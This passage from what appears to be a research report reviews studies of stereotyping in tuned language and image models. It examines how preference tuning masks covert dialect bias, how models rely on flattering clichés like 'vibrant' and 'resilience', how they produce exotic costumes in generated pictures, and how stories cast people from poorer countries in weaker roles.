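Researchers can avoid most of these problems by doing the tuning themselves. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Meta's base model Llama 3 8B on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, collected by Anthropic. Of their three methods, one trains a separate reward model, as OpenAI did, and the other two learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers. They then applied matched guise probing to the base model and the tuned copies.

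Before tuning, Llama 3 already tied African American English to both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English to the neutral ones in between. None of the three tuning methods changed this overall pattern. Mistral's base model started with a different pattern, which also persisted after tuning.

After one of the direct methods, the traits' covert associations in Llama 3 had risen by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. If the association with the dialect rises slightly and by a similar amount for every trait, favorable or not, the ranking of traits hardly changes. The overt associations fell by 0.365 on average, a larger and much less even change. Preference training therefore had more effect when the prompt named the group, which agrees with Hofmann and colleagues.

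The overt associations did not turn favourable. Every model that Barnhart and colleagues charted had negative overt favourability for African Americans, whereas GPT-3.5's overt associations were positive. The two studies used different models, and Barnhart and colleagues warn that their overt measurements are noisy because they average over only a handful of words for race, compared with thousands of tweets for the covert measurements. Still, their more controlled experiment did not reproduce the change from "lazy" to "brilliant", so that change should not be treated as a general effect of tuning.

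When Barnhart and colleagues first had Llama 3 imitate 100,000 example answers, as developers normally do, the later preference training shifted the overt associations by only −0.032, less than a tenth as much as before. They conclude that imitation makes a model's biases harder to change. If this holds for commercial models, their portrayal of groups may depend more on the people or models that wrote the examples than on the raters.

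The experiment was small by industry standards, using models far smaller than a leading chatbot and, for most of the training, a single pass through the data. Barnhart and colleagues also tried three passes, two other preference sets, and a version of the preference data in African American English, and the covert pattern persisted in every case. The dialect test is weaker than it sounds because the data was translated by GPT-3.5, which itself produces negative stereotypes of the dialect's speakers.

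### Chat models without the chat format

Another way to see what tuning covers up is to use a tuned model in a way it was not tuned for. Leidinger and Rogers had models complete the opening of a question, such as "Why are Asian parents", and removed the chat formatting, or template, from the prompts. The results below are for three of their seven models, with no extra safety instruction.

| | Toxic completions, with → without template | Sentiment (0–100), with → without template |
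|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 → 136 | 91 → 47 |
| Starling | 0 → 155 | 91 → 49 |
| Falcon | 162 → 90 | 48 → 51 |

Without the chat template, Starling and Llama 2 lost almost all of their favourable tone. Falcon did not get worse, although the paper's text reports a decline for all seven models. Falcon's developers had not used a chat template in training, so it serves as a rough control. Its result suggests that the other models' favourable tone is tied to the chat format and does not extend to everything they write about a group.

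Starling is a better example than Llama 2 because refusals explain little of the fall in its average sentiment score. The scores leave out refusals, and Llama 2 refused about 72 per cent of the prompts with the template in place. Without the template, Llama 2 answered many questions it had previously refused, so its score fell partly because the average then covered a different and nastier set of questions. Starling refused only 7 per cent of the prompts even with the template.

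A tuned model without its template still has its tuned parameters and is responding to an unfamiliar prompt, so the hostile completions show what survived tuning, not what the base model would have written. This is also not the mask in the strict sense, since the prompts named the group both with and without the template. With the template, Starling's completions scored 91 for sentiment but only 41 for regard, a separate measure of how favourably a text presents the people in it. Evidently, a text can be cheerful in tone without presenting people very favourably.

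Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared a model's internal activity when users described themselves as experts and as novices, and used the difference to measure how competent the model takes a user to be. In three tuned models, this measure sometimes varied with a user's race or gender even when the difficulty of the answers' language hardly did, whereas income affected both. In one version of Google's Gemma model, the measure was comparatively high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, contrary to what one might expect. An even-handed answer may therefore hide an unexpected preference rather than suppressed contempt, but without the matching base models there is no way to know whether tuning created that preference.

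### Refusing insults and allowing compliments

Newer commercial models rarely come with a public base version, so researchers can usually examine only the tuned version. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models, including small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The team works at Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing that developers' own safeguards fall short.

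In one task, the models had to fill in a blank in a sentence by choosing a group. Some sentences were insulting and others were complimentary. An Indian example is "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred". The choices were Brahmins, who traditionally stand at the top of the caste order, and three groups that stand lower in it or outside it.

| Basis of the groups | Refused negative sentences | Refused positive sentences |
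|---|---|---|
| Race | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| Caste | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Country | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Social class | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The models were several times more likely to refuse an insult than a compliment, which is consistent with the suspicion that safety rules target denigration but allow favourable generalisations. The country row is the most relevant to this report because it compares the United States, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada with India, Sri Lanka, Kenya, Somalia and Nigeria.

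But the compliments in this test mostly went to the privileged group. When the models answered, they nearly always made the stereotypical choice, which meant "pure" for the Brahmin and "polluted" for the Chamar, a caste long treated as untouchable. This is a different failing from calling Somalis resilient. The results show that tuned models rarely hold back from positive generalisations, but not whether they tend to make them about marginal peoples. The models rarely refused either compliments or insults. Even for race, they let 86 per cent of the insulting sentences pass.

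The paper's broader claim, that tuning moves bias from direct questions to indirect ones, is less well supported. When asked which group should hold authority or receive resources, a very direct question, the models gave stereotypical answers 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent when they completed sentences, an indirect task, and about 54 per cent when they judged which of two scenarios was more plausible, another direct task. The type of task clearly makes a large difference, but the results don't follow the paper's division between direct and indirect tasks.

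Kumar and colleagues also report that stereotyping is stronger for kinds of bias with few published tests. The average score was 0.73 for caste, which has one test, and 0.61 for race, which has seven. If developers mainly fix what researchers measure, small and little-studied cultures would be the last to benefit. The evidence for this is thin, though. Gender has eight tests and scored 0.65, the same as country of origin, which has one. Kumar and colleagues also accept that they can't show that the number of tests is the cause.

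### How far this carries to poorly digitised cultures

None of these studies compares a base model with its own tuned version on descriptions of a poorly digitised culture. The two that come closest to isolating the effect of tuning are about African Americans, who have written a great deal online. Hofmann and colleagues could run their test only because thousands of tweets in African American English were available and models had already learned associations with the dialect.

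That condition may well fail for a people with little text online. Suppose a message contained a phrase typical of English speakers from the highland town. A model whose training data rarely included the phrase could not associate it with highlanders, so the phrase would not trigger any covert stereotype of them. Tuning could then replace hostile clichés with kind ones wherever a prompt named the town, and the dialect test would find no bias, mainly because the model did not recognize the dialect.

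The two studies of nationalities include places such as Chad and South Sudan, but one nationality can cover many cultures. South Sudan is home to the Dinka, the Nuer and dozens of other peoples, and a story about "the South Sudanese" may not be about any of them in particular. A newer paper that also works by country, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), comes with a public collection of stories that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote about 236 countries in early 2025, along with word counts and sentiment scores. These stories come from a single tuned model, so they provide only the "after" half of a comparison.

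Open models could supply both the base and tuned versions for this comparison. Borah and colleagues have already run such pairs side by side on questions of manners in many countries, and the same models could just as easily describe a Nuer cattle camp or a Dinka wedding. It would be harder to find Nuer and Dinka readers to judge the results, but they would be needed because a sentiment program would score a stereotype like "hopeful, hardworking South Sudanese" as a success.

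## Celebratory and exotic portrayals in generated text and pictures

Sentiment scores miss flattering clichés, so researchers have used other measures to find them. Some count the words that a model uses mainly for particular groups. Others measure how similar a model's texts or pictures about a group are to one another. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, who compared models before and after tuning, most of these researchers had only finished models to study, so their results describe tone and variety but give little evidence about whether tuning caused either.

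### Words that a model saves for some groups

The "marked words" method of Cheng and colleagues takes its name from linguistics, where a form is marked if it has something extra, such as the ending that turns "dog" into "dogs". Social groups can be marked too. For example, American writers often mention a person's race only when the person isn't White, which makes White the unmarked default.

Cheng and colleagues first collected descriptions by giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 groups, which combined five ethnicities with three genders. Each model generated 15 answers to each of six wordings per group, for a total of 2,700 descriptions.

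The researchers then looked for words that set a named group apart from the default. Suppose "heritage" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about one group and 10 times in 10,000 words about White people. Its odds are three times as high in the first set, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Counts of 3 and 1 would give the same ratio but could easily differ by chance, so the method divides the logarithm by its standard error. For counts of 30 and 10, the standard error is roughly the square root of 1/30 + 1/10, or 0.37, which gives a z-score of about 3.0. Counts of 3 and 1 would give a z-score of only 0.95.

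Cheng and colleagues kept the words with a z-score above 1.96. A word with no real association with the group would pass about one time in forty. They also adjusted the counts for how common each word was in the rest of the descriptions. For a combined group such as Black women, a word had to pass in comparisons with both White people and men.

The words that distinguished Black characters included "strength", "strong", "community" and "resilience". For Latino characters they included "vibrant", "passionate", "proud" and "dancing"; for Middle Eastern characters, "religious" and "headscarf"; and for White characters, "blue", "fair" and "freckles". "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in descriptions of Black women and other women of colour. A White man written by GPT-4 mentions that his skin reddens if he is careless with sunscreen, while an Asian woman's eyes "seem to hold the stories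 and secrets of my ancestry".

The descriptions were extremely positive, averaging 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on the VADER sentiment scale, which has a maximum of 1. The words that distinguished the groups averaged only 0.05, because words like "almond-shaped" and "olive" are neutral. Much of what set the groups apart was a preoccupation with looks and ancestry, which a sentiment score doesn't measure.

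Cheng and colleagues also compared the models with people, which most later audits do not do. An earlier team had asked Black and White Americans to describe themselves, both as they were and as they imagined being the other race. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the same request and counted words from published lists of stereotypes about the two groups. The models used these words more often than people did, but only neutral or kind ones such as "tall" and "athletic". Eleven words on the lists, including "criminal", "poor" and "lazy", never appeared in the models' descriptions. People drew on a wider range of stereotypes, including unpleasant ones.

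However, GPT-3.5 used words from the list of stereotypes about Black people more often for White characters than for Black ones, partly because it also described White men as tall and athletic. A fixed list of stereotypes can therefore mislead, which is one reason to identify distinctive words from the descriptions themselves.

Those models date from 2022 and 2023, but newer ones use similar vocabulary. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to five tuned open models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, two of OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma 3. "Vibrant" was again among the ten most frequent marked words for Hispanic women, and "resilience" for Black men and women. "Heritage" made the top ten for eight of the twelve non-White groups. White people also got clichés, such as "yoga" for women and "computer" and "beer" for men,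 but these words refer to things a person does or buys rather than anything inherited.

Larger models did not do better in this set. The 70-billion-parameter Llama and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma used more marked words and gave more uniform descriptions than a 7-billion-parameter OLMo.

The same few words recur in models from four developers, so one company's guidelines probably aren't the whole explanation. The developers may share a source of text, or they may tune their models in similar ways. Neither study included base models, so the results can't distinguish between these possibilities. But scarce data can't be the only cause if models reduce even American racial groups, who have written so much online, to a short list of compliments.

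### More favourable than public opinion

The human comparison in *Marked Personas* covered only two racial groups. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) covered 87 groups of people in the United States, from nurses and hackers to Hindus and Native Americans. They asked each model for 50 characteristics that most Americans would associate with each group, and used software to rate how favourable the answers were on a scale from −1 to +1.

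ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) averaged 0.187, and the chat version of Mixtral averaged 0.262. An earlier survey collected people's own answers about such groups. The table gives ratings for three kinds of characteristic.

| | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral (chat) | Llama 3 (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.135 | 0.334 | 0.442 | 0.078 |
| Morality | −0.022 | 0.272 | 0.417 | −0.089 |
| Health | −0.307 | 0.175 | 0.219 | −0.070 |

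The prompt was about what Americans believe, so a flattering answer misreports American opinion.

The base version of Llama 3 averaged −0.03 overall, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This fits the idea that tuning makes the tone more favourable, and Nicolas and Caliskan suggest that human feedback and other safeguards may be responsible. They are right not to claim more, because the three models come from different companies and the prompt for Llama 3 had to be reworded as a sentence to complete. A comparison with Llama 3's chat version would have been more informative.

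Averages like these can leave out the most sensitive cases. ChatGPT returned only warnings for terms referring to Black people, so the researchers dropped that category from its results. The favourable tone was also uneven, since the models still described poor people more negatively than rich people in most respects. Few of the 87 categories are cultures, and the closest to a poorly digitised culture is "Native American", a single label for hundreds of peoples.

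### How alike the portraits are

A model that praises every member of a group could still praise each one for something different. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* by having ChatGPT write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. ChatGPT wrote 500 texts about each group in each of 13 formats, such as a biography, a funny story and a horror story.

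Lee and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning, so similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The researchers compared all 124,750 possible pairs of the 500 texts.

Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, while the gap between women and men was only 0.04. The ethnic differences are moderate, and they also appeared with six other ways of computing the embeddings. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time.

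The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice". One hero shattered stereotypes with his compassionate heart, and the other defied them with his intelligence and compassion. Both portrayals are flattering and center the plot on the man's race. This focus may explain some of the measured similarity, because texts that keep returning to race will resemble one another even if their characters differ. Readers still get less variety, though that is not quite the same as every character having the same personality.

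Psychologists have found that people also see lower-status groups as more uniform than dominant ones, and that members of lower-status groups often see their own groups this way. ChatGPT could have learned this pattern from ordinary human writing, without tuning.

### "Traditional" dinners and clothes

Studies that vary the country come closer to covering poorly digitised cultures. In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral openings such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". They covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including food, music and clothing, and took 100 completions each time.

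Some answers named specific foods, such as couscous and merguez sausages, while others gave only a generic phrase, "traditional Algerian cuisine". Li and colleagues report that answers about Asian, Eastern European, African and Islamic countries often began with "traditional", in as many as 30 per cent of cases with Llama 2 and almost 100 per cent with GPT-4. This was much rarer for English-speaking and Nordic countries. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the count also included answers that only repeated the name of the nationality.

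GPT-4 differs from the other two models in developer, size and training data as well as tuning, so its tuning may not be why it uses the word more. Li and colleagues left a comparison of training methods to future work.

The researchers then listed the foods, musicians and other things that each model linked with a country, discarding phrases like "traditional Albanian music" because they named nothing specific. The number of different items left, a rough measure of variety, differed widely between regions.

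Li and colleagues used RedPajama, a large public text collection, to test whether models give longer lists for countries that appear more often in training text. For exercise routines, countries with more text had more variety in Mistral (a rank correlation of 0.35) but less in Llama 2 (−0.29). The test is weak because RedPajama isn't the exact training data of either model. It doesn't confirm the plausible idea that models portray a culture with less variety when less has been written about it.

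### One story with 193 sets of names

A model can use the right names and foods and still write a story with nothing else specific to the place. Suppose it writes a story about honesty for a child in the highland market town. A boy buys bread, notices that he has too much change and returns the extra. With a different name, food and currency, the same story could be set in Ohio. In another version, a girl admits that her brother opened the water channel on a neighbour's night, a plot that depends on the town's dispute over water rights. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, call the first approach templated localisation and the second holistic localisation.

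Researchers had five tuned models write children's stories for 193 nationalities on 125 topics, such as honesty and corruption. Each model wrote 120,625 stories, five per prompt. The researchers then tried to find out how much of each story depended on the nationality.

First, they scored every word by how much more often it appeared in stories for one nationality than chance would predict. They also trained a classifier, a program that predicts the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o Mini's stories it was almost always right, scoring 0.968 out of 1, against 0.005 for random guessing. Then they blanked out the words most closely tied to each nationality, 1 per cent of the vocabulary at a time. Once the top 11 per cent were blanked out, the classifier did no better than chance. Blanking out random words lowered its score less.

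Next, they measured how alike the remaining text was by counting the four-word sequences that two stories on the same topic shared and dividing by the number of distinct four-word sequences in the pair. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a blank, appeared for all 193 nationalities, and a school called "blank academy" or "blank elementary" appeared for 163.

| Model | Vocabulary blanked before guesses fell to chance | Overlap between nationalities, before → after | Same, as a share of the overlap within one nationality |
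|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 2.99% → 3.76% | 71% → 81% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 11% | 1.61% → 2.06% | 74% → 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.75% → 1.25% | 61% → 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.93% → 1.25% | 85% → 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 2.18% → 2.82% | 64% → 74% |

Blanking out words automatically makes texts more alike, since two different names become the same blank. To control for this, Bhatt and colleagues blanked an equal number of random words. The stories were less alike with random words blanked than with cultural words blanked.

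The overlaps are tiny, so these are not word-for-word templates. But the last column shows that, with the cultural words removed, two of GPT-4o Mini's stories for different nationalities were 83 per cent as alike as two for the same nationality, so little of the remaining wording depended on where the child came from.

The classifier result is weaker than it looks. The researchers trained the program on complete stories, so it presumably learned to rely on names and places and would do poorly without them even if the plots still differed. Training it on the blanked stories would be a fairer test. Even after the blanking, stories for the same nationality were more alike than stories for different ones, so some local difference remained. The overlap measure also compares wording rather than plot, and two stories can have the same plot but different wording. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge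 that children's stories may be an unusually uniform genre.

They also checked the local words against SeeGULL, a published set of stereotypes with ratings of how offensive each one is. In 61 countries, some of the words matched a stereotype. On average, the matches were neutral or harmless for 42 of these countries and offensive for the other 19, which were mostly in Africa and West Asia. Matches were rare, and the highest rate in GPT-4o Mini's stories, for Australia, was under 2 per cent. Language models generated SeeGULL's candidate stereotypes, so it may well include few stereotypes about little-documented countries.

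### The same clothes for every activity

Flattening is easier to see in pictures than in text, because an image generator has to show people wearing something. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared pictures of people from 13 countries in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Latin America with pictures of people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Their prompts, such as "Person from Libya getting groceries", also covered being at home or at work, cooking, hiking, and playing tennis, golf or soccer. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, made 25 pictures for each prompt.

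The researchers measured how much the activity changed the picture by comparing each image, such as one of a Libyan buying groceries, with images for the plain prompt "Person from Libya". They compared the images using embeddings, as Lee and colleagues did for text. A similarity near 1 means the activity changed almost nothing.

The average was 0.40 for the three Western countries and 0.74 for the other thirteen. Papua New Guinea scored highest, at 0.88, followed by Sudan at 0.81. Colombia scored lowest of the thirteen, at 0.63, well above the 0.42 for Britain and Australia.

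These scores measure sameness rather than exoticism, so a country whose people wore grey suits in every picture would score just as high. Ghosh and colleagues judged exoticism by looking for clothes or ornaments that persisted whatever the person was doing. In the pictures, Mexicans wore sombreros to work, Egyptians wore the striped headcloth of the pharaohs on a flight, and people from Papua New Guinea went to the office bare-chested and in face paint. Americans and Britons were dressed for the activity, in aprons to cook and polo shirts to play golf.

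The judgement is based on the researchers' own reading. All four grew up in India, so they too were outsiders to places like Libya or Papua New Guinea. Separate research examines how people from the depicted cultures react to such images.

Ghosh and colleagues also made pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT. The published examples show the same costumes, but there was only one DALL-E 3 picture per prompt, compared with 25 from Stable Diffusion, so the examples can't show how often the costumes appear.

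The closest cases to poorly digitised cultures are peoples within countries. When prompts about Americans or Australians included the word "Indigenous", the pictures showed feathers and ornaments whatever the activity. In a picture of Indigenous Americans in parliament, the members sat around a fire. People from India's north-eastern states, including Nagaland and Assam, tended to appear in red. Ghosh and colleagues guessed that red might be common in the region's traditional dress but weren't certain, so even researchers from the same country found it hard to tell a cliché from a fair detail.

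Exotic pictures aren't always celebratory. In pictures of people "at work", Indigenous people handled sticks in a rural setting, while other Americans sat at desks. Costume and apparent poverty appeared in the same picture, so a picture can both exoticize people and portray them as lacking.

The cause of such pictures may also lie outside the image model. In many commercial systems, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, usually without showing the user the new version. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected these rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They used 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", each in 31 combinations of country or region and language.

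The flattening score was based on words that a system added for one country and rarely for others. A country scored high if such words made up a large share of the additions and appeared across many unrelated scenes. If a system added "woven" and "ancestral" to the highland town's living rooms, police stations and bus stops alike, the town would score high. Rewritten prompts for the United States stayed closest to the rewritten prompts for scenes with no country. The systems added much more to prompts for non-Western countries, drawing on a narrow and often stereotyped vocabulary. Language may explain some of this difference, since prompts about Italy, for example, were in Italian, while prompts about the United States were in English.

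Urman and colleagues then ran an experiment that isolated the effect of the rewriting. They gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves, and kept all other settings the same. This part used only English prompts, about the United States, Britain, Australia and India. The rewriting introduced stereotypes into the pictures, so a language model was producing some of what looks like an image model's bias. Whether safety tuning taught the language model to write this way is still unknown, because the experiment varied the rewriting, not the tuning.

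DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 refused under 2 per cent of the prompts, but the refusals were disproportionately for political scenes in non-Western or authoritarian countries. A system that draws a country's festivals but not its politics makes the people look less like participants in public life, even if every picture is attractive.

### Did the prompt ask for it?

One possible defence of the models is that the researchers named a nationality in nearly every prompt. A user who writes "a Sudanese person" presumably wants the picture to look Sudanese, and a human illustrator with the same brief would probably add a recognisable detail too.

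This defence works fairly well against the simplest findings, because the mere presence of cultural markers is weak evidence of a problem. A request for a story "for a Kenyan kid" plainly invites some local detail. Li and colleagues count it as a sign of treating Algerians as outsiders when a model explains in brackets that harira is a lentil soup, but the model may just be helping a reader of English.

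But most of these studies named the default group as well. Ghosh and colleagues asked for Americans and Britons by nationality, and Cheng and colleagues asked for White people. If naming a group were enough to make a model add stereotypical costume, it would do so for Americans too. The defender could answer that English-speaking users assume a person is American unless told otherwise, so "Sudanese" adds much more to a prompt than "American" does. That may explain the difference, but it also means that the model is writing about Sudan for people who aren't from there, which doesn't justify the portrayal when the user is Sudanese.

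If the defence is right, adding detail to the prompt should also remove the costume. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues asked for people wearing caps. The images showed Americans in baseball caps but still showed Indigenous Americans in feathered headgear, even though the prompt had specified an ordinary item.

Lutz and colleagues also tested the defence by changing how the prompt conveyed a person's identity. Some prompts stated it directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), and some only implied it with a surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Others presented it as an interview in which the person answers questions about race and gender. Surnames and interviews each reduced the number of marked words in all five models.

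The surname result is ambiguous because a model can't apply a cliché to a group it hasn't recognised. The surname Jeanbaptiste was meant to suggest a Black American, but one model took Mr. Jeanbaptiste for a history enthusiast from Paris. The interview results don't have this problem, since the person states their group and the clichés still become less common. The label therefore doesn't determine how heavily a model uses clichés.

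The largest differences were in language. When asked in English to think of a Hispanic person, the larger OLMo model wrote almost 99 per cent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, according to language-detection software. It wrote none in other languages when the prompt used a surname or an interview format. But the interview format made switching languages slightly more common in the smaller Llama model, so no single wording solves the problem in every model.

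These results are also a reason not to read too much into any one audit, since a different template might have produced fewer clichés from the same model. They may not help the highland town much, because a model might not recognize its surnames or its dialect, and an interview adds no knowledge of the place.

Bhatt and colleagues had no stories by local authors to compare with the generated ones. Kenyan writers given the same brief might also write about a boy who gets too much change at a shop, in which case the shared plot would reflect the conventions of children's stories more than those of AI.

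## Studies in which negative portrayals persist after tuning

Cheng and colleagues found flattering vocabulary when they prompted a model to describe somebody. But many ordinary requests involve somebody who is ill, poor, struggling or wrong, such as the patient in a story about a doctor or the opponent in a debate. In several recent studies, tuned models tended to give those roles to people from poorer or non-Western countries, sometimes in warm language.

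### Who plays the weaker part

In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched 500,000 very short stories for characters from outside the United States. An earlier team had collected the stories by giving 100 prompts 1,000 times each to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Half the prompts described characters of equal standing, such as two American partners on a date. The other half had a stronger and a weaker character, such as an American doctor and a patient in need. How models portray these characters matters in practice because in 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a pilot in which immigration officers practised interviewing refugees simulated by AI.

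A word like "Mexican" may describe a patient or a restaurant, so the researchers trained a language model to identify which character, if any, a country's name referred to. The model scored about 0.98 out of 1 on examples they had labelled by hand.

In the stories with unequal roles, characters from other countries appeared 8,919 times in the weaker role and 145 times in the stronger one, a ratio of about 61 to 1. None of the characters in the stronger role came from an African country. Italy accounted for 42 per cent of the 145, and all but two of those stories used the favourable cliché of someone of Italian descent teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food.

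The ratio exaggerates the models' own preference, because the prompts had already called the stronger character American. To put a Nigerian in that role, a model had to produce something like an American doctor of Nigerian descent, whereas a Nigerian patient already fitted the prompt. A fairer test would also include prompts for stories about a doctor who treats an American. But the prompts don't explain which nationalities the models gave the weaker character. Mexico came first, with 18.4 per cent of the weaker characters, followed by France with 12.4 per cent and India with 12.2 per cent. Since France came second, poverty can't be the only reason a foreigner gets the weaker role.

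Such characters were also uncommon. They appeared in about 3.6 per cent of the stories with unequal roles, and in most of the rest the weaker character had no stated foreign nationality. In the stories with equal roles, the models mentioned foreign food, languages and destinations 11,620 times, but only 210 stories had a character from another country. Nguyen and colleagues report this as 1.8 per cent and compare it with the 14.3 per cent of US residents born abroad, but their figure is a share of the stories that mention a foreign country. The share of all the stories with equal roles is below 0.1 per cent. Erasure explains only part of that gap, since the prompts asked for Americans and a 100-word story seldom includes anyone's birthplace.

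### How many parts each nationality gets

The researchers also measured variety across the 150 parts a character could play: 50 in the equal scenarios, 50 stronger ones and 50 weaker ones. For each country with more than 15 mentions, they worked out how its mentions were spread over these parts. An algorithm then grouped countries with similar spreads, and the researchers calculated the entropy of each group's combined spread.

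Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over its possible values. It is the sum of each role's share multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign changed. If a group's characters were always the doctor's patient, the entropy would be 0. Two equally common roles would give 1, eight would give 3, and all 150, if equally common, would give 7.23. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common roles, shown in the third column below.

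| Countries | Entropy | Equivalent number of parts | Most common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | 2.75 | 7 | New employee mentored by a software developer (59.3%) |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | 2.90 | 7 | Doctor's patient (57.5%) |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | 2.97 | 8 | Nurse's patient (50.5%) |
| France, Japan, the UK, Brazil and ten others | 4.27 | 19 | Friend who learns a life skill (19.5%) |
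| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | 4.66 | 25 | Pupil struggling in a foreign-language class (17.7%) |

One of GPT-4's stories for the second group takes place in "a makeshift clinic in rural Guatemala". Dr Elizabeth Osborne, a highly skilled American cardiologist, diagnoses a girl's failing heart with a scanner she has brought from the United States, and saves her. The girl is unnamed and does nothing. A sentiment program might well rate this favourably, since it is full of dedication and ends with a life saved, but the story is close to the worst case when judged by the roles it gives its characters. Wainaina's satire describes its foreign hero almost exactly.

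In a story for the first group, an American developer called John notices the "brilliant but unpolished talent" of a shy Indian recruit, Raj, and becomes his "American father". The story compliments Raj and makes him dependent on John in the same paragraph. PaLM 2 wrote a less polite story in which an American tells his wife, "a Chinese immigrant", to take out the rubbish and wash the dishes because, he says, men don't do chores, and she gives in.

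Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most countries of the Global Majority, which they define as the 135 members of the Group of 77, a United Nations bloc of developing countries, appear as one-dimensional characters. The clusters support this only in part. Five of the seven countries in the most varied cluster belong to the Global Majority by this definition, while Russia and Ukraine, which don't, are in the least varied cluster. Combining countries also raises the score. If one country's characters were always patients and another's always pupils, the two countries together would look more varied than either alone. The cluster with France combines fourteen countries. The score also counts which scenarios a nationality appears in, so a hundred quite different patients would still count as one role.

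Scarce text can't be the whole explanation, since Indians and Russians have put enormous amounts online. Haiti, Nepal and Guatemala are probably closer to being poorly digitised, and a single role in a hospital story accounts for more than half of all appearances by their group. The researchers acknowledge that counting by nation leaves out stateless and Indigenous peoples, so a Maya patient in the Guatemalan clinic would count only as Guatemalan.

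### The same countries in the stronger part

The researchers' second study removed the American from the prompt. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, write 292,500 stories, 30 for each combination of 195 countries and the same 50 unequal scenarios. This time the stronger character always came from the named country, as in "a star student from Iran who mentors a struggling student".

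Foreign characters nearly disappeared. Only 172 stories gave any character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, always in the weaker role. The United States accounted for 21 of these, and the Netherlands was second with 6. This is reasonable evidence that the earlier pattern did not come only from favouring whichever country the prompt names. Otherwise, Iranian mentors would have had foreign pupils about as often as American mentors did.

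Nguyen and colleagues also argue that the change of model made little difference, because 1.4 per cent of the new American stories had a foreigner in the weaker role, compared with 1.8 per cent in the first study. But the 1.8 per cent is a share of all 500,000 stories, and half had no weaker role. The comparable figure is 3.6 per cent. The newer model may therefore be less likely to put foreigners in the weaker role, though the change of wording from "American" to "from the United States" could also have had an effect.

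To see how the portrayals differed, the researchers looked for short phrases that set the Global Majority stories apart from the others. They scored each phrase by multiplying its frequency by a weight that is larger for phrases found in fewer texts, then compared its scores in the two sets. They left out phrases containing a country's name and grouped the most distinctive of the rest by theme.

| Theme | Global Majority | Other countries |
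|---|---|---|
| Speech and kindness | "said softly", "patiently explained" | "offered help", "patient kind" |
| Past and future | "packed memories", "new beginnings" | None |
| The body | "eyes sparkled", "squeezed hand" | None |
| Setting and work | "bustling market", "mango tree" | "coffee breaks", "brightest stars" |
| School | None | "final exam", "clear explanations" |

One story has an affectionate tone throughout, but the woman's role in it is to do household chores. An Ethiopian man smiles softly in "the warm Ethiopian sun" and asks Saba to fetch water from the well and do the laundry. She understands "the unspoken rhythm of their life", and the story ends under "the vast African sky".

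The chores in the Ethiopian story probably came from one of the 50 scenarios, which was used for every country and has a person tell a romantic partner to do the chores. In an Ecuadorian story, the woman asks, in her "soft Ecuadorian accent", and the man washes the dishes. In the Ethiopian story, the model added the well, the sun, the sky and the couple's wordless contentment. These details are typical of exoticism, and they make a life without running water look picturesque.

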